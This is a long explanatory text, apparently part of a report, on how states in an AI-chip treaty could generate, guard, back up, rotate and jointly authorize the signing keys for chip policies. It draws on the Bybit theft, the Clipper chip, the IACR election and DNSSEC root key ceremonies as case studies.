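B's officials generate the key inside an HSM, which signs with the private key but releases only the public key. The random numbers used to generate the key must be unpredictable. If a flawed generator could produce only a trillion different keys, an attacker could compute the public key for each and look for the one that matches B's. B can reduce this risk by combining numbers from several independent generators, so that an attacker has to predict all of them. Petrie recommends the same precaution for the random challenges in off-switches.

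An ordinary commercial HSM is enough for separate signatures. Porechna points out that any device with a standard signing function can be used, and that quantum-resistant keys will also work as vendors add the new signature schemes to their firmware.

B must then prove that it holds the private key. Each of the other four parties sends B a fresh random number, and B signs a message containing all four numbers, its own name and the name of the treaty. An old signature would fail this test because the numbers are new. Without the test, a copying error or a faulty HSM could leave B with a public key that nobody can sign for, and the parties might not notice until they needed B's signature on a policy.

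### Lost keys and stolen keys

Even cryptographers lose keys, as happened in the 2025 online election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result. According to the association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), all three had to take part so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part of the key, and nobody could read the result.

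The association voided the election and decided to repeat it with a 2-of-3 threshold, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). It also replaced the trustee and promised clearer written procedures, according to Turner, an editor at the news site Digit. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the new threshold lets two colluding trustees decrypt votes without the third, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Another reader suggested 3 of 5 instead. If each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key, the count fails 14 per cent of the time under 3 of 3, 0.7 per cent under 2 of 3 and 0.1 per cent under 3 of 5. The association could therefore have kept its protection against two colluding trustees by recruiting two more people and adopting the 3-of-5 threshold.

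Losing a signing key does less permanent damage. The policies B has already signed remain valid, and the other parties can authorize a new key for B. Until they do, B can't sign, so any one of the other four can block an update.

B could protect itself with backups. A 1995 draft US standard for organisations that hold other people's keys called for at least two copies in independent locations, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Petrie also recommends several encrypted backups in different places. But each full copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key, so B can instead split the backup into pieces with Shamir's scheme. A thief who gets one piece then learns nothing about the key.

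The table compares these options. It assumes that over the life of the treaty each site has a 5 per cent chance of losing what it stores and a 1 per cent chance of letting a thief copy it, independently of the other sites.

| Storage | Chance that B loses the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One HSM, no backup | 5% | 1% |
| HSM and two full copies | 0.013% | 2.97% |
| HSM and three pieces, any two of which rebuild the key | 0.036% | 1.03% |
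| HSM and five pieces, any three of which rebuild the key | 0.006% | 1.00% |

Five pieces do better than two full copies on both counts, though they take twice as many sites. B should recombine the pieces only inside a new HSM, since a technician who combined them on an ordinary computer could keep the result. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a war could destroy every site in the country, and a single ministry that ran all of them could copy every piece.

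*It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) raises two objections to backing up signature keys. The first is that a business has little need for spare copies of its employees' keys, because it can revoke a lost key and issue another. This is less true under a treaty, where B can't issue itself a new key without its rivals' approval. The second objection applies fully. A key's owner can hardly deny a signature if no other copy of the key exists, but a backup makes a claim of forgery believable. If B double signed, it could blame a thief who had found the backup.

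Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a single theft. This helps only if B stores the keys separately, since a thief who broke into a shared vault would take them all.

### Who can order a signature

If one official could operate the HSM alone, anyone who bribed or threatened that official would control B's vote. B could instead give tokens to five officials and set the HSM to sign only when three of them present theirs. The five might come from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the AI regulator, the cybersecurity agency and the legislature. One corrupt official then couldn't sign alone, and B could still sign if two officials were ill or abroad.

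Firms that hold digital assets already use a similar arrangement, which Porechna describes: a program counts the approvals before the HSM signs, so the protection depends on that program. An administrator who can lower the number of required approvals from three to one can sign alone, so changing the settings should require at least as many officials as signing does.

With a 3-of-5 rule in every state, an outsider who relied on corrupting officials would have to corrupt twelve, three in each of four governments. But if each head of government can order three officials to sign, four leaders are enough.

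### Why two agencies of one government are one party

The United States once tried dividing a key between two of its own agencies. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police decrypt them with a court order. The manufacturer gave each chip a unique key and split that key in two. One half went to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. NIST said surveillance required both halves.

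The split offered some protection against a corrupt employee or a break-in at one agency, but none against the government that ran both. The National Research Council noted that everyone in the executive branch answers in principle to the president. The Treasury, one of the keepers, could also conduct wiretaps itself in some circumstances, so it might have its own reasons to want the keys. Froomkin added that no specific legislation backed the safeguards, and that the government could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. NIST told senators that the government was looking for alternative keepers outside the Cabinet departments.

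Foreigners had even less reason to rely on the arrangement. The National Research Council thought the best argument for having the government keep the keys was that voters can replace a government that misbehaves, but foreign customers don't have that remedy. It considered foreign governments highly unlikely to buy Clipper devices for secure communications. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 phone encryption units in four versions, and the version that contained only the Clipper chip had gone mainly to US government customers.

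The US government later proposed that private parties hold the keys, and sought support abroad. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, France backed the idea, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The European Commission rejected it in October 1997. This is only indirect evidence about custody, because the four countries objected on civil-liberties grounds and might have opposed the policy whoever held the keys. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive factor was the US technology industry's argument that it would lose foreign markets.

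Stewart Baker, who was general counsel of the US National Security Agency when Clipper was announced, said in an interview that he thought it might have been made acceptable abroad. For example, the keys for a version sold in Turkey could have been held there, subject to Turkish courts. Baker said nobody wanted to try it. A treaty that gives each state its own key applies the same idea.

The parties should therefore count governments rather than keyholders. Suppose B persuaded the others to give one of the five seats to its defence ministry and another to its science ministry. Under a 4-of-5 rule, B could pass an update with the support of only two other governments, and could block any update by itself. If B's judges are independent, giving its courts a key might restrain its leader, but a rival would be unwise to rely on that.

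### Signing the wrong thing

A state can guard its key perfectly and still sign something it never meant to approve. On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving its authorised signers, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports. Bybit kept the money in a Safe account that released funds only with at least three signatures. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Investigators later found that they had instead got into the computer of a developer at Safe, which ran the web page the signers used. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened next:

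1. The attackers added code to the web page that did nothing unless one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the targeted account.
2. The code saved the genuine transaction, a routine internal transfer, and substituted another.
3. The signer's device signed the substitute.
4. The code put the genuine transaction back on the page, with the signature for the substitute attached, before passing it to the next signer.

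The substitute transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it overwrote the record of which program controlled the account, giving control to a program the thieves had written. They could then empty the account without any more signatures. The equivalent under a chip treaty would be a routine-looking policy that replaced the list of authorised signers.

Bybit's signers trusted a web page that showed them false information. Nobody broke the signature scheme or stole a signing key. The signers' own devices may have shown that something was different, but in code that was hard to read, and Bybit had approved a similar-looking operation the month before. Requiring more signatures would not have helped much, because every signer saw the same page.

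The same could happen to states that reviewed policies through a shared portal. A single successful attack could then be enough, whatever the threshold, as it could if all the devices that store the keys shared a flaw.

Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that show in readable form what they are signing, and accounts that can do only what their owner needs. They also think an internal service that checked each transaction against preset rules might have prevented the theft. B could run a similar check on a computer separate from the one that prepares the file. For a minor update, the signing device could display "training cap: 10²⁶ FLOP" and refuse to sign anything that changed the list of signers.

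### Building the firmware independently

A complete firmware update is too long for a small screen, so the officials would see only its hash, which is 64 hexadecimal characters with SHA-256. People tend to compare only the first and last few. An attacker could match four at each end by varying an unused part of a malicious file about 4.3 billion times, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The officials should compare all 64 characters, or have a separate device do it.

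They also need a trustworthy hash to compare against. The best way for B to get one is to review the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and translate it into firmware on its own machines. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be open source and auditable, which would make this possible. If B's firmware has the same hash as the file the other parties propose to sign, B knows the file came from the code it reviewed.

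However, the same source code doesn't always produce the same file. *Reproducible Builds in Language Package Managers* (2026) lists several reasons. For example, the program may contain the name of the folder it was built in, or its parts may end up in a different order because the computer worked on them in parallel. One such difference is enough to change the hash. A build without any of these differences is called a *reproducible build*. The developers of the Go programming language eliminated ten causes, and since August 2023 their tools have been bit-for-bit identical whatever computer they are built on.

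The parties would have to agree on the exact versions of the tools as well as the source code. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, singles out timestamps as a problem. The usual solution is to have every builder use the same fixed date instead of the current time.

Experience with much larger systems is encouraging. van Baal-Ilić reported that over 95 per cent of a release of Debian, a free operating system, was reproducible on the most common type of PC processor. Paul (2026), writing on a Debian mailing list, distinguished between stress-testing whether a program can be rebuilt under varied conditions and reproducing the files that users receive. A treaty needs those files to be reproduced exactly, but for far less software than an operating system.

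A state might copy another's hash instead of doing its own build. If four states relied on the fifth's build, an attacker who compromised the fifth's machines could deceive all five. To discourage copying, each state could first publish a hash of its own result combined with its name and a secret random number. After all five had published, they would reveal their results and random numbers. A state that had built nothing would have no result to commit to, unless another state privately gave it one.

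Matching hashes don't show that the source code is harmless. All five parties could miss the same subtle flaw or use the same doctored compiler (the program that translates source code into firmware). B can guard against a doctored compiler by building the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler. B still needs people who can find a flaw that a rival's best engineers have tried to hide, and smaller states may have to borrow them from an ally.

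A mismatch would also give a reluctant party, such as B, an excuse not to sign. Because the parties have agreed on the tools and settings, the others can ask for B's file and look for the cause. If B refuses to share it, they will suspect that its real objection is to the policy.

### Coercion, coups and insiders

The internal quorum is most useful against a few disloyal officials. The National Research Council distinguished insiders who abuse their access from outsiders who break in, and warned that electronic connections between key holders make break-ins easier. B needs its key so rarely that it can keep the HSM offline and use it only for the treaty. An insider then can't hide an extra policy among routine files, because every signature the device makes needs an explanation.

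A coup is harder to guard against. The new rulers may seize the HSM and replace the five officials or threaten their families, and the chips will accept the resulting signature like any other. B could program a delay of, say, three days between a request and a signature, and have the HSM's operators notify all five officials when the delay starts. The wait would matter little for a policy that changes every few months, and it would give loyal officials some time to act.

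They might use the time to destroy the key. They would have to destroy every backup too, or the plotters could restore it. Without the key, the plotters could not sign, but every update would need signatures from all four other parties until B got a new key. The power to destroy the key is also dangerous. If one official could do it, a foreign power could stop B from signing by bribing that person. If it took two, those two could stop B from signing, whereas blocking a signature by refusing to take part takes three.

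Custody rules offer no protection when a foreign power pressures B's government itself. If a powerful ally threatened to cut off B's energy supplies, the government could order all five officials to sign, and every internal procedure would work as intended. The treaty's threshold would then protect the other parties, because the ally would still need enough other signatures to meet it.

### What the other parties can check

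B's rivals have a stake in how well B guards its key. A thief who steals it needs only three of the other four keys to authorize an update, the same number as an attacker that is itself a party.

The rivals can test at any time that B controls a working key by asking it to sign new random numbers, but they can't tell from B's signature whether three officials approved it or one. The parties could make B's three-of-five rule visible by listing all five officials' public keys on the chips and requiring signatures from three. But one person could secretly hold all five private keys, and the chips would need an update whenever an official left.

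Some HSMs can sign a statement that they generated a key internally and will not export it. Trusting that statement requires trusting the manufacturer, which certifies the device with its own key. B could order a manufacturer under its jurisdiction to certify a false statement, but may suspect a back door in an HSM from a manufacturer under a rival's jurisdiction.

Inspection could help without revealing the key. Suppose B brings ten identical HSMs to a meeting. The other parties choose nine to take apart, and B generates its key in the tenth while they watch. If B had tampered with one device, there would be a 10 per cent chance that it was the one left to hold the key. If B had tampered with two or more, the inspectors would open at least one of them. The inspectors would learn the devices' design but no secrets, because the nine they open have never held the key. The custodians of the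 internet's DNS root, the top level of its naming system, already admit outside witnesses to their key ceremonies.

This works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering. Backups make inspection harder, because the inspectors would have to examine every device that received a piece of the key, and B might not want them to know where the pieces are. Even a flawless inspection can't show who will give the officials their orders a year later.

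## Replacing keys and changing the set of signers

A chip's *trust anchor* is the set of public keys it accepts when checking a policy. The parties will have to change these keys during the chip's life, if only because keys become riskier with age. Suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance of copying any given key in a year. After ten years, the thief has about a 0.48 per cent chance of holding at least four of five keys. If the parties replace all five keys every year, the thief has to copy at least four in the same year, and the chance over the decade falls to about 0.0008 per cent.

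Other changes come without warning. A party may suspect a theft, or researchers may break a signature algorithm. States also join treaties, leave them, split and merge.

When an update changes the list of signers, FlexHEG's Algorithm 1 checks it only against the keys already on the chip. If four parties approved a new list with mistyped keys, every chip would install it, and nobody could sign anything for those chips again.

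### A quorum of the old keys and a quorum of the new

The Update Framework prevents this by accepting a new key list only if it carries enough signatures to satisfy both the current list and the new one. The old quorum shows that the change is authorized, and the new quorum shows that the incoming keys work. A party on both lists can count towards both quorums.

Suppose a treaty with a 4-of-5 rule admits a sixth party, F. If the parties still required four signatures, two double signers could cause a conflict instead of three. They choose 5 of 6, so a conflict would take four. Later, B replaces its key with B′.

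| Key list | Keys | Rule | Signatures the list needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 4 of 5 | None, because the factory installs it |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 5 of 6 | 4 from list 1 and 5 from list 2 |
| 3 | A, B′, C, D, E, F | 5 of 6 | 5 from list 2 and 5 from list 3 |

Signatures from A, B, C, D and F are enough for list 2, so E alone can't keep F out. The five founders could also pass list 2 without F's signature. If an official had mistyped F's key, no one could sign with it, and the 5-of-6 rule would in practice be 5 of 5. The parties can prevent this by also requiring a signature from every key that is new to a list.

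A chip that sat in a warehouse during both changes still holds list 1. Its operator brings it list 2, list 3 and the current policy on a memory stick.

1. The chip confirms that list 2 is numbered exactly one above its own list. It finds signatures from A, B, C, D and F, which satisfy both rules, and stores list 2.
2. It does the same with list 3, which A, B′, C, D, E and F have signed. Five of those keys are on list 2 and all six are on list 3.
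3. It checks that list 3 has not expired. List 2 may have expired long ago, but that doesn't matter for an intermediate list.
4. It checks the policy against list 3.

If the operator loaded list 3 first, the chip would reject it because of its number, even though A, C, D and E are already on list 1. After several more changes, the chip might not recognise any of the signers, so it needs every list in between. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, a list with six keys and six signatures takes about 22 kilobytes, so decades of them are easy to store.

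Until the warehouse chip catches up, it still trusts any four keys from list 1. A thief who collected four retired keys, perhaps after their owners had stopped guarding them carefully, could sign a false list 2 and the chip would accept it. The Update Framework deliberately ignores the expiry date of the list a device starts from, so that old devices can catch up. A treaty might set a limit, say three years, after which a stored chip may catch up only with inspectors present. The parties should also destroy retired keys, though none can be sure that the others have done so.

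### Keys fixed in the silicon

If the list of signers can be updated, a thief with four stolen keys could sign a new list containing only the thief's own keys. A chip that installed this list would never again accept anything from the real parties.

In Petrie's off-switch design, the factory builds the public keys into the circuit, so no later file can change them. Petrie prefers this to writing keys into fuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong ones by accident or on purpose. A thief with enough stolen keys could still sign licences for these chips, but couldn't stop the parties from signing licences too.

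The parties couldn't stop the thief either. They also couldn't admit a new state, drop a state that had left or retire a broken algorithm on any chip already made. Petrie's partial answer is to put several kinds of security block in each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, and others would use no cryptography at all and check a licence against a large store of secret bits. If an attacker could forge licences for one kind, the others would still halt the chip. But if the authorizers lost the keys for just one kind, those blocks would also halt the chip.

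For a treaty, the updatable list looks like the better choice. The parties will probably need to change an algorithm or a member during a chip's life, while the theft of four well-guarded keys should be rare. The parties can make such a theft rarer still by copying another feature of The Update Framework, a separate set of "root" keys that stay offline and sign only key lists. Each state would then have two keys, one for policies and one for lists. If someone stole four policy keys, the parties could use their root keys to replace them.

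The first list has to reach the chip some other way. Asokan and colleagues note that devices using The Update Framework must receive their root keys through a separate channel, for example at manufacture. Inspectors who pull finished chips for testing should therefore check which keys the factory installed.

### New shares of the same key

If the chips hold one joint public key instead of a list of keys, the parties can replace their key shares without updating any chips. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed renewing the shares periodically without changing the secret.

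In the earlier example, A, B and C held 10, 2 and 5 as shares of the secret 7. These were points on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* in arithmetic modulo 11. To refresh the shares, each party picks a random line that equals zero at *x* = 0 and privately sends the others their points on it. Each party then adds the numbers it receives, and its own point, to its old share. If the three random lines add up to 4*x*, the new line is 7 + 7*x* and the shares become 3, 10 and 6, but the secret is still 7. A thief who stole A's share before the refresh and B's share after it would compute 2 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 120, which reduces to 10, not 7.

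A thief must steal *m* shares between one refresh and the next. Parties with separate keys get the same protection only by changing the key list on every chip, because a leaked signing key "stays leaked until a public key rotation" (Porechna).

Refreshing works for a fixed group. When the membership changes, a departing holder cannot safely pass its share to its replacement. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows why with an example of five holders and a scheme meant to survive the theft of two shares. An attacker breaks into the first and second holders and, after the handover, into the replacements for the second and third. The attacker never controls more than two holders at a time but ends up with three different shares, which is enough to rebuild the key.

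The safer method is *resharing*, in which enough of the old holders each split their own share among the members of the new group. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* describes a protocol that can change the number of holders and the threshold at the same time. Suppose A, B and C admit D and move from 2 of 3 to 3 of 4. Two old holders, A and C, carry out the change:

1. A hides its share, 3, in the random curve 3 + *x* + 2*x*². C hides its share, 6, in 6 + 4*x* + *x*².
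2. Each sends every member of the new group one point on its curve. D, at *x* = 4, receives 6 from A and 5 from C.
3. D combines them using the old weights for A and C, which are 7 and 5. The result is 7 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 67, which reduces to 1, and this is D's new share.

The others do the same, and the new shares are 9, 5, 6 and 1. They lie on the curve 7 + 5*x* + 8*x*², so any three holders can use the secret 7, which nobody has reassembled.

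An old holder could sabotage this by splitting a random number instead of its real share. Each new holder would see points that fit a proper curve, but the group would end up with shares of a different key. *Pivot* (2026), which includes resharing in a protocol for another use of shared keys, therefore requires a proof that links each old holder's curve to its certified share. The redistribution protocol has the new holders check the old shares against a public commitment to the secret, which the old holders supply. If the old holders disagree about the commitment, the new holders can't tell who is lying and must try different groups of old holders until one works. Under 4 of 5 with one liar, that could take five attempts. States would have an easier time because the joint public key is such a commitment, and the new holders can read it from any chip. If the parties have also kept a public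 key for each share, as FROST allows, they can identify the liar immediately.

A thief with less than a quorum of old shares and less than a quorum of new ones can't combine them to recover the secret. If the threshold changes from 4 of 5 signers to 5 of 6, the old curve has four unknown coefficients and the new one has five. The secret is a coefficient of both, so there are eight unknowns in total. A thief with three old shares and four new ones, one short of each quorum, has only seven equations.

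### Old shares that nobody deletes

Four old shares, however, still give the whole key, because resharing does not change the secret. Resharing protects the key only if enough holders delete their old shares. In a 4-of-5 scheme, two deletions are enough, because the three remaining old shares are useless even to a thief who gets them all.

The parties can't check that anyone has erased their old share. Copying a share leaves no trace, and a state could wipe its HSM in front of inspectors while keeping a backup in another vault. A statement from the HSM would cover only that device. Rivals also have a reason to keep their old shares. If four founders did so after F joined, they could go on signing under the old 4-of-5 rule, without the fifth signature that the new rule requires. The chips would accept those signatures because the public key is the same.

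Refreshing shares without secure deletion is easily shown to be impossible on classical computers, as Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*. They show that quantum computers could do it, but that does not help states building chips now.

With separate keys, a chip enforces the new rule once it has the new list, so old keys work only on chips that don't have it yet. This is a strong argument for separate signatures in a treaty whose membership is likely to change. A joint key still requires some chip updates, since a new signature algorithm means generating a new joint key and installing its public half on every chip.

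### Stolen and lost keys

Under the 4-of-5 rule with separate signatures, the parties can recover from the theft of one key. If a thief only copies B's key, B still has the original, so B and any three others can sign a list that replaces the stolen key. If the thief also destroys the original and its backups, all four of the others must sign, and any one of them could demand concessions from B first.

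The new key list protects only the chips that install it. An operator could skip it and still load the next policy if four parties whose keys had not changed signed that policy. Each policy should therefore name the oldest key list under which a chip may install it. To keep running, a chip then has to drop the stolen key by the time its current policy expires.

If a thief has *m* keys, chips will accept the thief's signatures as the parties'. The Update Framework's specification recommends replacing the keys through a separate channel and warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible". The parties could quickly issue a new list of keys, and a chip that installed it first would reject the thief's list. This would protect chips whose operators cooperated. An operator working with the thief would install the thief's list instead, and only new hardware would then bring that data centre back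 under the treaty, because the chips' tamper-resistant enclosures make repair by hand impractical. Separate root keys would let the parties recover from the theft of *m* policy keys, but not from the theft of *m* root keys.

Under 4 of 5, permanently losing two keys is just as final, because the three remaining parties can't sign anything, including a list with replacement keys. If each key has no backup and a 5 per cent chance of being lost, the figure used earlier, the chance that at least two of the five parties lose theirs is 2.3 per cent. With the three-piece backups described earlier, that chance is under two in a million.

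The parties could program a fallback rule in advance, such as letting three of the five sign a new key list if a chip has gone a year without a valid policy. But three parties who wanted to take over the treaty could then refuse to sign policies for a year and sign a new key list without the other two. Without a fallback rule, the chips would need new hardware.

### States that leave, merge or must go

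Suppose E withdraws from the five-party treaty and keeps its key. The other four can remove E by all signing a new list of signers with a 3-of-4 rule, which makes E's key useless on their chips. If any of the four refuses, E stays on the list.

E's operators won't install that list, so E's chips will still trust list 1. When their policy expires, the chips will stop or fall back on a restrictive baseline, because E has only one of the four signatures needed to renew it. If E leaves the treaty, it therefore loses the use of its chips unless the others sign a policy that releases them. E can still build or buy chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie expect that this would be gradual enough for other states to react, and point out that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

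If D and E became one country, it would hold two of the five keys and could block any update alone. The other three would need its signature to take away one of those keys. If A split in two, whichever successor held the vault would control A's vote, and both might control it if each had enough pieces of the backup. The other four could settle the matter by signing a new list, provided they all recognised the same successor.

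Expulsion is hardest when the rule requires every party's signature, because the offender would have to sign its own removal. Aarne and Petrie describe the case where this would matter most, in which a state secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then withholds its signature from any change to the rules. Only that state would be free of the restrictions, and Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. No protocol can remove that state from the list of signers on chips that follow a strict unanimity rule. The other states would have to build new chips with a different initial list and replace the old ones, which by the earlier estimates would take years.

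The parties could write an exception into the chips at the start, so that a new list of signers that removes one party doesn't need that party's signature. A chip can check this easily by comparing the old and new lists. But four parties could then expel the fifth for objecting and pass whatever policy they wanted. A unanimity rule with this exception therefore protects each party about as much as a 4-of-5 rule. If the exception applies again to the smaller group, three of the remaining four can expel the next one.

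## What the signing of the internet's DNS root shows

Since 2010, several people have had to act together to use the key at the top of the internet's naming system. Machines all over the world rely on that key, and its keepers have replaced it twice. This arrangement is probably the closest long-running practice to signing chip policies, although a single organisation controls what the key is used to sign.

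The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for .org, .jp and every other top-level domain. Someone who could forge DNS answers could send a bank's customers to a fake site. An extension called DNSSEC prevents this by having each level sign its data, including a record that identifies the keys of the level below. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, start checking signatures from one public key they already hold, the root's key signing key (KSK). A resolver with a false KSK could accept forged answers for any name. A resolver that checks signatures but lacks the genuine KSK rejects genuine answers, so its users can't reach websites.

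ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, has an affiliate called PTI that keeps the key signing key (KSK). The company VeriSign keeps a second key, the zone signing key, and uses it to sign the root zone. PTI uses the KSK only to sign the root's set of keys, which includes VeriSign's.

### Inside a signing ceremony

PTI has two secure facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and holds a signing ceremony about four times a year. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), signing takes at least seven people in four roles:

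1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers give access to the HSMs and to the officers' cards.
3. Three of seven "crypto officers" unlock their deposit boxes, each with a physical key, and take out their cards, which PTI stores in tamper-evident bags.
4. The officers insert their cards into an HSM one at a time, which activates the KSK.
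5. The HSM signs VeriSign's keys for the coming quarter, once staff have confirmed that they came from VeriSign.

The officers come from the wider internet community and have no ties to PTI, ICANN or VeriSign. Their cards never leave PTI's premises, and PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly gives every card the same PIN, 11223344. In practice, an officer contributes by attending with the key to a box.

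Anyone can watch the key ceremonies held by IANA, the name under which PTI manages the root. For the Culpeper ceremony on April 30, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the proposed script and a copy annotated on the day. It also includes the HSM's log and the signing computer's operating system, with a SHA-256 hash. Staff also destroyed two old HSMs, and IANA posted the certificates. Auditors examine the system every year, and IANA (2026) reported the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025.

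PTI also makes encrypted backups of the KSK. Rebuilding the decryption key takes five of seven recovery key share holders, who are also outsiders. Unlike the officers' cards, their shares are kept in places they control. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, a check that states could copy for the pieces of their own backups. PTI recently switched to HSMs from a different vendor but kept the same thresholds of three of seven to operate and five of seven to recover. On the new devices, crypto officers can also hold the recovery shares.

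PTI assumes that each trusted person has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, and chose these combinations so that the chance of a complete set of conspirators is under one in a million. A rough calculation for signing also gives a chance below one in a million. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is 0.38 per cent. PTI has two people for each of the two safe controller jobs, and the chance that both pairs include a dishonest person is 0.95 per cent. If there is only one possible administrator and one possible witness, the overall chance is about 9 in 100 million.

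Most of that protection depends on people acting independently. The administrator, the witness and the safe controllers work for the organisations that run the root. If management ordered all four to cooperate, only the officers would still be acting independently, and the chance would rise to 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 270. Even that figure assumes that nobody forces open the deposit boxes, which are inside PTI's own safe. The cameras and sealed bags couldn't prevent a break-in, though they would make it hard to hide.

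### Switching on a key and voting on a policy

The crypto officers do not decide what goes into the root zone. When the operator of a country's domain asks to change its entry, PTI checks the request, and VeriSign edits the zone and signs it with the zone signing key, without any officer taking part. If PTI and VeriSign removed a country's domain unfairly, an officer could protest only by refusing to attend a later ceremony about something else, and that ceremony would go ahead unless at least five of the seven officers refused.

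Resolvers check one ordinary signature against one public key, so they can't detect the three-of-seven rule, and PTI could lower the threshold to two without updating any resolver. If a chip treaty used separate signatures, the guarantee processor would count the approvals itself, so no party could relax the rule privately.

The ceremony therefore resembles the arrangement inside one state, where three of five officials must present tokens before the state's HSM will sign. It is good evidence that such an arrangement can work reliably for more than fifteen years, but it offers very little evidence about whether five rival governments, each with its own key and interests, could keep agreeing on what to sign.

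States could borrow much of the procedure for their own keys. If a state published the script and let rivals' observers into the room, the observers could watch three officials present their tokens, which they couldn't verify from the signature alone, and confirm that the HSM signed the agreed hash. They still couldn't rule out that the state had a backup copy of the key and used it elsewhere.

The timetable is also worth copying. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) covers the February 11 ceremony in El Segundo, which signed the keys for the quarter starting April 1, seven weeks later. The Culpeper ceremony took place about nine weeks before its quarter. IANA also keeps the day after each ceremony in reserve. If treaty parties signed each policy that far in advance, a broken HSM or a cancelled flight wouldn't leave chips without a valid policy.

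### Who should hold the key?

Engineers and governments argued over who should control the root's signing key before one existed. At the time, the US Commerce Department had to authorise every change to the root zone, and other countries worried that DNSSEC would entrench that power.

In 2007 the Internet Governance Project, a research group, proposed taking governments out of the process. A few independent, non-governmental organisations would each generate their own keys and sign their own copy of the root zone. VeriSign, which maintained the zone, would merge the copies, and a resolver could check the result against any one signer's keys.

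In a chip treaty, that would be a 1-of-*n* rule. It handles refusals and breakdowns very well, because resolvers can rely on the remaining signers. It is weak against forgery, because one dishonest signer could mislead every resolver that relied on its key. To address this, the group proposed an audit in which the maintainer would compare the copies before publishing and find any signer that had altered the contents.

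Thierry Moreau, who commented on the proposal, thought an independent signer could not really be "rogue", since whoever made that judgement would have authority over all the signers. He preferred a mechanical rule, under which the maintainer would carry on while enough signers cooperated and turn DNSSEC off if too few did. A chip that counts signatures applies a mechanical rule without a maintainer.

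The following year VeriSign put forward its own plan, the *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008). It kept the existing roles of ICANN, VeriSign and the Commerce Department, and would have shared control of the KSK among the twelve organisations that operate the root servers, the machines that distribute the root zone. According to DNSSEC Blog's *VeriSign wants to share (a small part of) the DNSSEC keys* (2008), any five of the twelve could authorise new signatures.

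Brenden Kuerbis of the Internet Governance Project objected that nine of the twelve operators were based in the United States. The nine included the US Army Research Lab, the Defense Department's computing centres and a NASA research centre. Kuerbis argued that US authorities would have direct or indirect access to the five keys needed, and called for a quota of international operators.

A quota for foreign signatures would have been a better remedy than a higher threshold. To guarantee through the threshold alone that at least one foreign operator had agreed, VeriSign would have had to require ten signatures instead of five. Any three operators, including three American ones, could then have blocked a signing. Under a rule of five signatures with at least two from outside the United States, the nine American operators could not have signed alone, and a signing could still have gone ahead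 if one of the three foreign operators refused. Such a quota is a version of Simmons's rule that each side must agree separately.

Even with a quota, the operators would have depended heavily on VeriSign, which wanted to generate the keys and the operators' shares at its own data centre in Mountain View, California, where it could have kept a copy of the keys. VeriSign also wanted to spare the operators regular trips by making a stock of signed keys at the first ceremony. Anyone who controlled that stock could then have kept the root running for some time without asking the operators again.

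ICANN had submitted its own proposal on September 2, 2008, according to a timeline by ICANN (2008), but the Commerce Department did not let it publish the text. In October the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, opened a public consultation, with comments due by November 24 (NTIA, 2008). A critic quoted by CircleID (2008) said the department was asking the world to comment on its "plans to retain control of the root".

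Some replies put speed ahead of sharing. CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root* (2008) describes a filing by a group of DNSSEC engineers who wanted signing to begin soon and to be done by an organisation that people already trusted to put information into the root. Reid, who had worked with the DNS for almost 20 years, agreed in *Response to NTIA NoI on DNSSEC-signing the DNS root* (2008) that signing was overdue, but argued for a shared KSK. Reid wrote that no single organisation or jurisdiction should hold it, "no matter how benign", because the rest of the world had to accept the result. Reid also wanted different organisations to hold the KSK and the zone signing key, and suggested a backup site under a different legal system.

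The 2010 arrangement met some of these wishes. DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) noted that ICANN would run the KSK on behalf of the Commerce Department. VeriSign held the zone signing key. This gave Reid the separation between the two keys, and nobody who helps control one may help control the other. Outsiders could serve as crypto officers but got no share in the authority to sign.

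PTI and VeriSign now work under contracts with ICANN instead of with the US government, but both key facilities are still in the United States. The US government would not need any other country's permission to seize the key or shut down the ceremonies.

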